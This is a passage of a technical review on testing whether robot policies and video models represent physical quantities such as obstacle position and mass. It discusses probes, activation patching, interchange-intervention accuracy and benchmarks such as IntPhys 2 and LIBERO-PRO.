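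This result alone would not show that the robot represents the box's position, because a robot with the reflex "go right if there is a box on the left, and left if there is a box on the right" would behave the same way. A better edit places the box on the left against the wall beside the doorway, where it blocks nothing. The reflex would still send the robot right, while a robot that represents the box's position should take the shorter route on the left. The researcher can also choose a goal on the robot's side of both doorways, where neither edit should matter. The more combinations of goal and box position for which the researcher can predict the robot's route in advance, the less plausible it is that the robot relies on a list of reflexes.

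The edit has to continue at every step as the robot moves, because each new camera image shows the real box. If the network encodes the box's position relative to the robot, the edited position must change with each step too. The network may also hold redundant copies of the position, as V-JEPA 2 does for direction of motion, so a failed edit is weak evidence that the robot is acting on reflex.

None of the four studies ran this whole test. Taufeeque and colleagues came closest, but they erased a wall instead of moving it and measured the agent's plan instead of the route it took. Mini and colleagues changed the agent's route by editing its activations, but they moved the goal rather than an obstacle. Bush and colleagues describe levels in which walls appear or disappear partway through and the agent adapts its plan. This is useful evidence of flexible planning, but changing the walls changes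 the image as well as the activations.

For the agents without vision, the evidence against a reflex comes from their behaviour. Wijmans and colleagues compared them with a simple program that walks towards the goal and, when it hits a wall, follows it until the way is clear. Even when the researchers told the program whether to turn left or right at each wall, its efficiency was only 46%, compared with the agents' 62.9%. The agents also follow walls much of the time, but the program's rule alone can't explain how well they do.

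### What carries over to larger robots

The Sokoban and maze networks are unusually easy to interpret because their activations are laid out like the board, so a researcher who wants to edit a wall can use its position on the board to find the matching activations. A VLA's image tokens correspond to patches of a camera image, so an obstacle's place among them depends on the camera's viewpoint, and one object can hide another. The network would have to compute where the obstacle is relative to the arm, and it need not store the result as a map.

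A camera may also make a stored map unnecessary. When Wijmans and colleagues applied their map decoder to an agent with a depth camera, the trained agent's memory scored slightly lower than an untrained one's on the overlap measure (40.1% against 42.9%), but higher on accuracy averaged over free and occupied cells (61.8% against 53.1%). They suspect that agents learn to build maps only when no easier solution is available, and an agent that can look at a wall again has less need to remember it.

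The small agents were also trained differently from many VLAs. They learned from rewards, and routes that ended at a wall lowered their reward. Many VLAs learn by imitating demonstrations, most of which presumably avoid obstacles. *Quantile Head for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes an extreme case in which the researchers trained the action side of a VLA on two demonstrations, each passing a central obstacle with a sideways offset of 15 cm. A policy could reproduce either path without representing the obstacle. A simple first check, before examining the activations, would be to move the obstacle by 15 cm and leave everything else in place.

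Sometimes a component outside the VLA handles obstacle avoidance. *VLA-Stem* (2026) adds a small policy that receives a compact description of the obstacles and adjusts a frozen VLA's movements to avoid collisions. *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection* (2026) looks inside a VLA for signs that a robot has left its path, but a separate network steers the robot around obstacles, using a map built from laser measurements. We can't infer whether the VLA represents a box from the fact that such a robot avoids it.

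Tools for testing a VLA itself already exist. Researchers could fit the observer and controller that Buurmeijer and colleagues used for grasps and lifting heights to an obstacle's position instead, using simulated scenes where that position varies independently of the arm's path. If the two vary together, the observer may detect only the planned movement. The same problem would arise in a driving model if parked cars were always on the right, or in a legged robot if every step up came after a flat approach. In each case, researchers need scenes in which the same obstacle requires different movements depending on the goal.

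## Testing whether a model learned a law or matches familiar scenes

A law of motion applies to sizes, speeds and materials that never appeared in training, whereas a visual shortcut works only in scenes that resemble those in training. Researchers can therefore test for a learned law without examining activations, by choosing scenes where the two lead to different predictions and checking which prediction the model makes.

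### One collision, three ways to predict it

Suppose someone trains a video model on two-dimensional clips of balls that collide head-on without losing energy. All the balls have the same density, so mass grows with the square of the radius. In a typical clip, a ball of radius 2 and mass 4 rolls at 1 m/s into a resting ball of radius 1 and mass 1. If m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the moving and the resting ball, and v is the speed before the collision, the speeds afterwards are

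v₁ = v(m₁ − m₂)/(m₁ + m₂) and v₂ = 2vm₁/(m₁ + m₂)

The large ball continues at 0.6 m/s and the small one moves ahead of it at 1.6 m/s.

If we swap the masses but not the sizes, the large ball has mass 1 and the small one mass 4. According to the law, the large ball now bounces back at 0.6 m/s and the small one moves forward at only 0.4 m/s. A model that uses size in place of mass will still predict that the large ball rolls on, as before, so the large ball's direction is enough to distinguish this model from one that learned the law.

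The test is only fair if the clip contains evidence about mass. For example, the clip could begin with a standard ball of mass 1 hitting each of the two balls at 1 m/s, which sends the large, light ball off at 1 m/s and the small, heavy one at 0.4 m/s. If the researcher changes this opening but keeps the final scene identical, a prediction based on mass should change, while one based on size should not.

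A third kind of model has no formula and reproduces whatever happened in the most similar training clip. The table shows what to expect from each kind in four tests.

| Test | Copies the most similar clip | Formula with size in place of mass | Formula with mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar sizes and speeds in a new combination | Often wrong | Right | Right |
| Speed above the training range | Wrong, with a speed closer to those in training | Right | Right |
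| Large light ball hits small heavy ball | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| One ball passes through the other | High prediction error | High prediction error | High prediction error |

A model can therefore extrapolate well without representing mass. Impossible events are the least useful for distinguishing these three, because a ball passing through another is unlike anything in training and also breaks the physical law.

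### Simulated mechanics at increasing scale

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video diffusion transformers from scratch, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. Their simulator produced two-dimensional clips of a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, and a ball falling along a curve. The models had 22 to 310 million parameters, and the training sets held 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million clips. Each model received the first 3 frames of a 32-frame clip and generated the rest. A program located the balls by colour, calculated their speeds and compared these with the simulator's.

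Within the training range, the models predicted motion almost perfectly. For a ball at constant speed, the average error fell from 0.022 for the smallest model and dataset to 0.012 for the 310-million-parameter model and the largest dataset, close to the 0.010 error the tracking program made on the simulator's own clips. When the ball's size or speed was outside the training range, the same large model had an error of 0.427, about 35 times as high. More data did not reliably reduce this error. A medium-sized model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 as the dataset grew, and a 456-million-parameter model did no better.

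Kang and colleagues tested a model on one of the simplest physical laws, motion at constant speed, where a ball only has to keep moving as it did in the first three frames. They trained the model on speeds of 1.0 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4.0. When they gave it a ball with a speed in between, the ball's speed drifted towards one of the two training ranges. With a narrower gap between the ranges, the model usually handled the speeds in the gap correctly. Collisions followed a similar pattern, with the model doing well on new speeds that fell between training speeds but badly on those outside the training range.

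In another experiment, the training clips showed only fast balls, moving left or right at speeds of 2.5 to 4.0. When the test clip began with a slow ball, the ball sometimes reversed direction after the third frame. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model treated a training clip of a ball going the other way as the closest match. The model can't have been matching by velocity, because a ball moving right at 1.0 is closer in velocity to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5. It may have matched by appearance, since a slow ball hardly moves in three frames and those frames resemble the start of a clip in either direction.

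Results were better for new combinations of objects. Each scene showed a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object falling and colliding. The researchers reserved 10 of the 70 possible sets of four for testing, and people judged whether the generated videos looked physically plausible.

| Model size | Sets of objects in training | Training clips | Implausible, familiar sets | Implausible, new sets |
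|---|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |
| 90 million | 60 | 6 million | 3% | 24% |

Kang and colleagues conclude that developers should increase the variety of combinations, not just the amount of data. The experiment doesn't separate the two, because the number of clips rose tenfold along with the number of sets. Their single-ball results support the conclusion indirectly, since extra clips from the same range did not help. Even with only six sets of objects, the training clips covered every pairing of the eight kinds, so the new sets required the models to combine familiar interactions rather than work out unfamiliar ones.

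### Which cue wins

All the balls in these experiments had the same density, so no experiment compared a large light ball with a small heavy one. Kang and colleagues did test conflicts between other cues. They trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then gave it clips that began with a red square or a blue ball. In all 1,400 test cases, the model kept the object's colour and changed its shape, so a red square turned into a ball. In another test, the training clips showed slow red balls and fast blue ones. When a test clip began with a slow blue ball, the model kept it blue and sped it up.

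*How Far is Video Generation from World Model?* uses such pairs to derive an order of priority, with colour first, then size, velocity and shape. The evidence for the middle of this order is weaker. The conference paper reports that when colour conflicted with size, the size changed in all 202 cases. The project page describes these changes as slight and says the model could combine colour with size most of the time. It also says the model usually preserved both size and velocity, with a small preference for size at extreme values.

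Colour may take priority over shape because changing it alters more of the picture. A square and a ball of the same width differ only at the corners, which make up about a fifth of the square, while a change of colour affects the whole object. If training penalises errors across the picture, it penalises the wrong colour more than the wrong shape. The order might then change with larger objects, thinner shapes or another training objective, so it is risky to assume that the same order holds in a robot's world model.

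These were small models trained only on simple shapes. According to *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, later benchmarks of large video generators mostly show that the videos look plausible but fail under closer inspection, though results conflict on whether proprietary models do better than open ones. The paper also challenges Kang and colleagues' assumption that a model's internal knowledge is inaccessible and has to be inferred from its predictions. Its probes recovered speed and gravity from generators of the kind that did poorly on these benchmarks.

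### Prediction error on impossible events

Another approach is to measure how badly a model predicts an impossible event. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) did this with V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. The researchers gave the model some frames and defined its "surprise" as the distance between the predicted and actual encodings of the frames that followed. Each test paired a possible video with a matched impossible one. The researchers labelled the video with the higher surprise as impossible, so guessing would be right half the time.

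V-JEPA was right for 98% of pairs on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP (another benchmark of simulated scenes) and 62% on InfLevel. VideoMAE-v2, which predicts pixels, and two language models that accept video did little better than untrained networks. A V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of video still scored above chance on IntPhys. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a model can learn an intuitive understanding of physics from video without built-in knowledge of objects.

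The results for separate properties are more mixed. On GRASP, a smaller V-JEPA scored 98% on whether objects have support, 75% on gravity and 62% on inertia, while untrained networks scored 58%, 55% and 54%. It was not clearly better than an untrained network on solidity or collisions, and a law relating mass and velocity would matter most in collisions. Garrido and colleagues suspect that the model receives too few frames per second to follow events as brief as collisions.

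They also chose the number of context frames that gave the best score for each model and property. They did this for every method, so the comparison is fair, but each score is a best case. *Time-JEPA* (2026) used one fixed setting for all 2,048 GRASP pairs, with 2 frames of context and 14 to predict. V-JEPA scored only 50.7%. Two frames are too few to reveal an acceleration, so this setting may make falling objects harder to predict. The model scored 55.6% after further training on video, and a version trained on both video and physical measurements scored 57.8%.

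A high score does not show what the model failed to predict. An object that jumps across the screen violates continuity, but it also moves in a way that is rare in ordinary video, and either could explain the score. Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026), in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, tried to separate these explanations by flipping videos or playing them backwards, which preserves the general statistics of motion. A mirror image of a falling ball is still physically possible, while a ball that falls upwards is not.

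On GRASP, V-JEPA's surprise rose for videos that were upside down or played backwards but not for mirror images, as it should if the model had learned about gravity and inertia. On IntPhys, surprise was higher for mirror images than for the other two, which no physical law explains. The upside-down result on GRASP may also have another explanation, because those videos show the floor at the top, which would be unusual with or without gravity. Playing a video backwards avoids this problem because every frame stays the right way up.

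### IntPhys 2

The scenes in *IntPhys 2* are harder partly because objects stay hidden for longer. In one example, a ball rolls down a path towards a brick. It should bounce off, so a clip in which it passes through the brick is impossible. Without the brick, the bounce would be the impossible outcome. The main set has 1,012 videos, and another 344 have answers that are not public.

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, answers withheld |
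|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Cosmos, 4 billion parameters | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |

The main scores for models are the best from about a dozen settings. The last column comes from a single run, where V-JEPA 2's 56.4% equals 97 of 172 pairs. Random guessing would get 86 right on average and at least 97 about 5% of the time. The scores date from 2025, and newer language models may do better. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (December 2025) reported scores of 50% to 54% for four video models, including 52% for V-JEPA 2, and contrasted them with the same human score.

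V-JEPA's fall from 98% to 54% makes it hard to argue that it learned object permanence as a general rule. But part of the fall may come from limited memory, because the models take in only about 16 frames at a time. Spreading those frames over a long period makes motion jerky, while a short period leaves out any object that disappeared before it began. A person shown only the same short window might also do badly.

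Trained probes find more in these models than prediction error does. In one comparison from *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, a probe with attention over time got 78% of the IntPhys 2 test scenes entirely right from V-JEPA 2's activations, compared with about 17% for random scores. It still got 55% right with the frames shuffled, but only 18% with a single frame. With the newer V-JEPA 2.1, the score was 61% whether or not the frames were in order.

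So at least some of the probes' success doesn't depend on the order of events. This may or may not be a shortcut. If an object changes colour behind a screen, both colours appear in the clip whatever the order, and noticing them is a reasonable way to detect the violation. The probes also learned from scenes labelled possible or impossible, whereas the surprise test uses no such labels.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

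*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that predicts planetary orbits has learned the law behind them. Kepler could predict planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits, but Newton's law also gives the force on a planet and applies to much besides orbits. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a model that had learned Newton's law should be able to learn related tasks from a few examples.

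The method is called an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a tendency to extend limited data in one way rather than another. Unlike the probes in earlier sections, this one changes the model's weights. The simplest example is an agent on a row of five squares that moves left, moves right or stays put. It starts on square 1, so "right" and "right, right, left" both end on square 2.

The researchers give each square a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the model to predict the label for a small set of move sequences. They look at its predictions for other sequences, then repeat the process with new random labels. A few examples may not determine every label, so a single prediction can't always be marked right or wrong. But if the model has learned which square each sequence leads to, it should always give the same label to "right" and "right, right, left", which end on the same square.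 Sequences that end on different squares should often get different labels.

The two scores measure how far this holds, with 1 for a perfect model and 0 for an uninformative one. A transformer trained on such sequences scored 0.48 for treating the same square alike and 0.68 for telling squares apart, although the move it rated most likely was always legal. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. In the board game Othello, training did not improve the transformer on either score. Several results suggest that the models grouped different boards together if they allowed the same next moves, which was enough to predict a legal move.

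For the orbits, Vafa and colleagues trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. Given the positions of the planets and the sun at regular intervals, it predicted the next ones with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it on 100 small datasets whose labels were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. For comparison, they fitted an "oracle" model that receives these quantities directly. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

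They also fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law gives this as

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ the sun's, r the distance between them and G a constant. With 1% of the true forces in our solar system as training data, the predictions were poor. On a larger collection of solar systems, the researchers used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe the predicted forces. They got a different formula for each of five samples. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not even contain the distance. The oracle's predictions gave Newton's law every time.

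The comparison with the oracle is weakened because the oracle received the planet's mass, m₁, directly, while the transformer had little information about it. A light planet's path around the sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass. Even if the simulated sun wobbles, Jupiter would move it by about 0.005 astronomical units, which is less than the steps of about 0.014 to which the model's positions are rounded. This doesn't explain why the distance r is missing, though, because the positions reveal it. The strange formulas also deserve little weight. The expression cos(cos(x)) always lies between 0.54 and 1, so a search may return it when the predictions follow no simple pattern. Five such formulas show that the model did not apply one law consistently, but they don't show that it contained five other laws.

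### Whether fine-tuning destroys the evidence

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) replied in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning changes what it is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared several ways of extracting the force from the transformer, using 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range.

| Method | Average error | Correlation with true force |
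|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the original input | 65.2% | 0.45 |
| Linear probe, model frozen | 24.5% | 0.91 |
| Nonlinear probe, model frozen | 22.5% | 0.88 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 45.3% | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 81.5% | 0.05 |

The frozen model thus contained a good linear signal for the force, but full fine-tuning did not use it. Internò and colleagues traced the damage to the deeper layers, where fine-tuning left the activations very different from the originals. Among the neurons that changed most, the best correlation with speed or distance fell by about 0.15, while the best correlation with mass was unaffected.

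The paper describes this as erasing the physics, which is too strong for a drop of 0.15, but its explanation is plausible. All the fine-tuning data had the same star mass, so the model could reduce its error without learning a general rule. In our solar system, for example, the force on Earth changes by only about 7% over a year, so a model that only recognised which planet it was tracking would predict the force's strength quite well. This suggests the failure came partly from the narrow data, not only from changing the weights. If the linear probe learned from a wider range of stars, as the paper's general description of its probes suggests, the probe had an advantage in the table's comparison.

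Fine-tuning can also give a model an ability it didn't have. Internò and colleagues tested models trained to simulate exploding stars, none of which predicted the explosions well. Linear probes for energy had an error of 140%, but a fully fine-tuned model had an error of only 18%, so it must have learned much of the answer from the labels. Fine-tuning doesn't always do harm. On two other fluid simulations, it did almost as well as the linear probe.

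The reply is less convincing when it calls nonlinear probes invasive, as it does fine-tuning. A probe can't damage a frozen model, and on the orbits the nonlinear probe did about as well as the linear one. Nonlinear probes can do some of the calculation themselves, as the section on probes explained, but this is a separate problem from damaging the model.

Reading a force from a model's activations also does not show that the model learned the force law. Internò and colleagues ran symbolic regression on their linear probe's predictions and recovered a formula that adds 1/r² to a term that depends on the distance and the star's mass. Newton's law multiplies 1/r² by both masses, and the recovered formula omits the planet's mass. The probe was trained on the true forces, and a wide network contains many nonlinear functions of position that a linear probe could combine into something like 1/r².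 Fitting the same probe to an untrained transformer would show how much of the result comes from this, but the baselines listed for the orbits do not include one.

The two papers therefore answer different questions, and both results can be true. The reply shows that failure after fine-tuning is poor evidence that the original model lacked information about force. Vafa and colleagues show that any information about force the model had did not lead it to Newton's law when it had to learn a new task. Their result matters more to someone adapting a robot's world model to a new object, while the frozen probe is the better tool for finding out what the existing model contains.

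*From Kepler to Newton*, a paper at ICML 2026, traces the transformer's failure to its training. Vafa and colleagues' model chose each coordinate from about 7,000 separate tokens, so it had to learn that neighbouring positions are close together. The paper replaces these tokens with continuous numbers, which preserve closeness from the start, and trains the model to tolerate errors in its input. According to Internò and colleagues, the paper also restricts how far back the model can look, and the resulting transformers learn Newtonian motion almost perfectly. The restriction makes sense because a model with a long history can fit an ellipse to past positions, as Kepler did, without calculating a force. The original failure therefore seems to come from how that model was trained rather than from a limit on all transformers.

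### Robot policies in altered scenes

LIBERO-PRO applies the same idea to robot policies by changing the objects, their starting positions, the instructions or the surroundings in the standard LIBERO tasks. Some of these changes cut success from above 90% to near zero, the collapse that Swann and colleagues cite.

The original tasks are a weak test because they closely resemble the training demonstrations. If the bowl is always in nearly the same place, a policy can succeed by repeating the demonstrated movement, even without representing the bowl's position. The collapse is good evidence that these policies depended on familiar layouts.

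The policies may still have had information about where the bowl was. Suppose a network calculates a ball's speed correctly, but its output stage has only learned to draw balls moving at up to 4 m/s. Given a ball at 6 m/s, it would draw one at 4 m/s, even though a probe on the earlier layers would read 6 m/s. An experiment on the project page for *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?* points to the same kind of problem. A collision model received the physical state as numbers alongside the video frames, but its errors outside the training range were slightly higher than with the frames alone. The model had the right state in its input but had not learned what to do with unfamiliar values.

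A robot policy can fail in even more ways. After someone moves the bowl, the network may still encode the old position. It may encode the new position, but the part that produces actions may repeat the old movement. Or the arm may set off correctly and then miss because small errors carry it into positions that no demonstration covered. A success rate of zero doesn't distinguish between these failures.

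To find out which one occurred, a researcher could freeze the policy and fit a probe for the bowl's position on images with bowls all over the table. Without this variety, the probe may fail in the altered scenes even if the policy encodes the bowl's position. The researcher then moves the bowl, runs the policy, and compares the probe's reading with the place the arm reaches for. If the reading follows the bowl but the arm goes to the old place, the policy encodes the new position but isn't acting on it.

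Decoding a visible bowl's position correctly from the image encoder is weak evidence that the policy uses it, because the encoder will probably preserve that position either way. If the position can be decoded correctly from the action expert while the arm reaches for the wrong place, that would narrow the fault down to the last few steps between the image and the movement. Patching in the bowl's position from a familiar scene could then show whether those steps respond to it.

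## Judging a claim that a model represents a physical quantity

Asking where a policy loses track of the bowl assumes that some of its activations represent the bowl's position, and researchers disagree about what that requires. Philosophers have long asked the same question about brains, and *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns their answers into tests for language models. On Harding's account, activations represent a property of the input if they carry information about it, the system uses that information in its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property. These criteria aren't specific to language, so they apply equally to a robot that lifts boxes.

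### Three criteria and their tests

To test whether a model's activations carry information about a physical property, train a probe to predict the property from them and score it on held-out inputs. A good score sets a minimum on how much information the activations carry, but a bad score is only weak evidence that the information is missing, because a better probe might still find it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that even a good score doesn't show that the model uses the information.

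To test whether a model uses its information about a property, Harding proposes an intervention that makes every plausible probe for that property less certain while leaving probes for other properties roughly unchanged. If the output then gets worse, the model was using the information. The intervention has to affect every plausible probe because a model may store the same information more than once. In V-JEPA 2, for example, deleting one copy of a ball's direction leaves dozens of others. Nobody can check every possible probe, so Harding suggests training several and treating them as a sample.

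The second condition guards against false positives. Suppose the directions for mass and gripper position are 60° apart in activation space. Projecting out the mass direction also shifts the position reading by half the mass reading, since cos 60° = 0.5. The arm may then miss the box for a reason unrelated to mass. Some disturbance is unavoidable, and Harding suggests comparing it with the effect of random interventions of the same size.

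The test for the third criterion is to correct the activation in a case where the system fails. The 20 cm foam block from the first section weighs 0.2 kg, but the system pulls it with a force of 39 newtons. If a probe for mass reads 4 kg, and editing the activation so that the probe reads 0.2 kg brings the force down to about 2 newtons, the wrong value seems to explain the error.

However, a policy that registers only size would pass this test too. The "mass" probe would then be reading size, and a reading of 0.2 kg would correspond to a wooden cube with 7.4 cm sides. The policy would pull with 2 newtons because the edit reduced the size it represented, which had been correct before. Checking the other properties reveals this, because a probe for size would now read 7.4 cm instead of 20 cm. Harding accepts that when two properties are closely correlated in training, it may be indeterminate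 which one the activations represent. This policy's behaviour helps to decide, because its force follows size even when a block's mass is not what its size would predict.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time, which makes the resulting claims less general. This restriction is useful for robots because a policy might use mass when lifting a box but not when timing its braking while carrying one. A paper should therefore name the task it tested. Both *Representation in large language models* and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) leave out the criterion that a representation can be wrong, and the latter calls it redundant for its purposes. The criterion is worth keeping for robots because people often study a policy's internals to explain its failures.

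Few robot experiments have tested it. Hong and colleagues came close when they steered a model to counteract camera noise, but they did not correct its reading of any single quantity.

### Swapping a mass between two collisions

A policy can meet all three criteria for mass without following any physical law. To claim that a network follows a particular formula, researchers have to compare its internal steps with those of the formula. The theory behind this comparison is causal abstraction. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out that we already know every low-level cause inside a neural network, because we have all its weights and activations. They add that we still lack a simpler account that people can follow, and a way to tell whether it is faithful to the network.

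In this theory, an algorithm is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. It abstracts a network if the network's activations can be mapped to the variables so that changing a variable always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching activations. The usual test is an interchange intervention, which sets one variable to the value it has for another input, in both the algorithm and the network. In the network, this is activation patching, with the algorithm used to predict the new output.

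Suppose a 1 kg ball rolls at 2 m/s into a resting 1 kg ball. By the formula from the previous section, where m₁ is the striking ball's mass, the resting ball leaves at

v₂ = 2m₁v/(m₁ + m₂)

which is 2 m/s here. With a 3 kg striker at the same speed, it leaves at 3 m/s. The clip must also give evidence of the striker's mass, such as an earlier collision with a standard ball.

The researcher runs the model on the 1 kg clip but replaces the supposed mass component with the one from a 3 kg clip. The predicted speed of the second ball should rise from 2 to 3 m/s, and the striker should roll on at 1 m/s instead of stopping. If the 3 kg ball was drawn larger, the striker must keep its smaller size from the 1 kg clip. Otherwise, the swap has changed size as well as mass.

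A single swap can mislead, so the table shows the second ball's predicted speed for different things the component might carry, with the 3 kg ball rolling at 1 m/s and at 4 m/s in its own clip.

| What the component carries | 3 kg ball at 1 m/s | 3 kg ball at 4 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the prediction | 2 m/s | 2 m/s |
| The striker's mass | 3 m/s | 3 m/s |
| The striker's speed | 1 m/s | 4 m/s |
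| The striker's momentum, m₁v | 3 m/s | 12 m/s |
| The second ball's final speed | 1.5 m/s | 6 m/s |

With the slower ball, mass and momentum give the same answer, because dividing a momentum of 3 kg·m/s among the original masses also gives 3 m/s. With the faster ball, the two answers differ by a factor of four.

Researchers therefore repeat the swap over many pairs of clips and report interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), an IIA of 100% means the algorithm abstracts the network exactly, and a lower score measures how close it comes. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) also describes IIA as a graded measure of faithfulness.

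Speeds are continuous, so the researcher has to choose a tolerance. If 170 of 200 predictions fall within 0.1 m/s of the speed given by the formula, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 85%, with a margin of error of about 5 points if the pairs are independent. The score also depends on the choice of pairs. If the striker has the same mass in both clips in half the pairs, a component that has no effect on the prediction still scores 50%. Counting only pairs in which the swap should change the answer avoids this problem.

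Harding adds that swapping between inputs assumes the model estimated the mass correctly in the source clip. If the model estimated 2 kg for the 3 kg ball, the swap should give 2.67 m/s, and the researcher would wrongly count it as a failure. A probe reading from the source clip would help identify such cases.

### Many explanations for one behaviour

More than one explanation may get a perfect score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list many candidate explanations and check each one. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

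They first looked for circuits that compute XOR correctly with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found about 536 per circuit. In a second search, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them. They found 159 matches with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

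The problem grew with network size. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers went from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once lowered the number, but adding gates beyond about four didn't lower it further. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

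The explanations differ less than these counts suggest, because a circuit with one harmless extra connection counts as a new circuit. XOR also has only four input combinations, so no further input can distinguish explanations that agree on all four. The number of possible collisions is unlimited, so researchers can often find one where two explanations disagree.

For example, a model might represent the ratio of the two masses, r = m₁/m₂, instead of each mass. The formula then becomes v₂ = 2vr/(1 + r). As long as the resting ball weighs 1 kg, the ratio equals the striker's mass in kilograms, so swaps can't show which one the model represents. The researcher could instead take the component from a clip where a 6 kg ball hits a 2 kg one. If the component represents mass, the prediction for the original clip becomes 2 × 6 × 2/7, or about 3.4 m/s. If it represents the ratio, which is 3, the prediction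 is 3 m/s.

Some differences between explanations don't affect the claim. Another algorithm could first compute the speed of the two balls' centre of mass, m₁v/(m₁ + m₂), and then double it. Both algorithms require the striker's mass, so a researcher can conclude that the model represents it without knowing which algorithm the model uses.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied this problem in five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, so the right answer after "A B C D … A B C" is D. For each model, they used an automated search to extract circuits three times for each of four word-frequency bands, from rare to common, and for a control, which gave 75 circuits in total.

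The models seem to copy rare and common words by the same mechanism, even though circuits from different bands had different connections and those for rare words were larger. Connections found in only one band also helped in the others, and a core shared by most bands kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. Interchange interventions showed that activations could be swapped between bands. Even repeating the search within one band gave different circuits that did the same job.

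To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks to copy a word after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. In six of these networks, separate components handled copying and recall, and the tests detected the difference. For the original task, the tests can't rule out specialisation among individual tokens or features inside a component.

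When scoring a circuit, many researchers keep all the outgoing connections of its components, including those the search rejected. In the same study, this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

The same mistake is easy to make with physics. If a search finds one circuit for slow balls and another for fast ones, the researcher should test each circuit on the clips used to find the other before claiming that the model has two mechanisms for speed. Repeating the search and keeping only the connections that recur in most runs gives a more stable circuit.

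Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. They compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. If uniqueness matters, they doubt that choosing the simplest circuit is enough, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an explanation. They suggest also requiring a causal reason for every part an explanation leaves out. Their networks are far smaller than any robot policy, but they argue that anyone who expects non-uniqueness to disappear in larger networks should show why.

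### When the map does the work

Interchange interventions depend on the map from activations to variables. The simplest map assigns each variable its own neurons. A more flexible map rotates the activation space and assigns some of the new coordinates to each variable, so a variable can be spread over many neurons. Researchers usually train the rotation to make the interventions succeed.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any reversible map is allowed, however nonlinear, almost any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that every layer preserves all the information in the input and that, for every possible output, each layer has some activation that produces it.

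In the collision example, suppose a network stores thousands of clips, finds the closest match to each new one, and happens to answer every test correctly. It never computes a mass. But if its activations preserve the whole clip, the map can compute the mass from them and put it in a separate coordinate. After the researcher swaps that coordinate, the map has to turn the result back into an activation. The assumptions guarantee that some activation makes the later layers output 3 m/s, and the swap succeeds because the map solves the collision problem itself and returns that activation.

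Sutter and colleagues then showed that such maps can be learned in practice. Their task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". IIA reached 100% with nonlinear maps even in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. With linear maps, it came close to 100% only in the fully trained model. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find a suitable map. In a different task, IIA for one of three algorithms stayed near 50% with every map they tried. They attribute this to the nonlinear map's limited capacity.

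One reply is to allow only linear maps. A rotation can't compute the outcome of a collision, so it is much less able to perform the computation attributed to the network. But this restriction makes sense only if the network encodes the quantity linearly, and Sutter and colleagues found that even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task. They see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Harding's approach to probes suggests a partial answer, which is to allow only maps that the later layers could plausibly compute, but it leaves open how to identify them.

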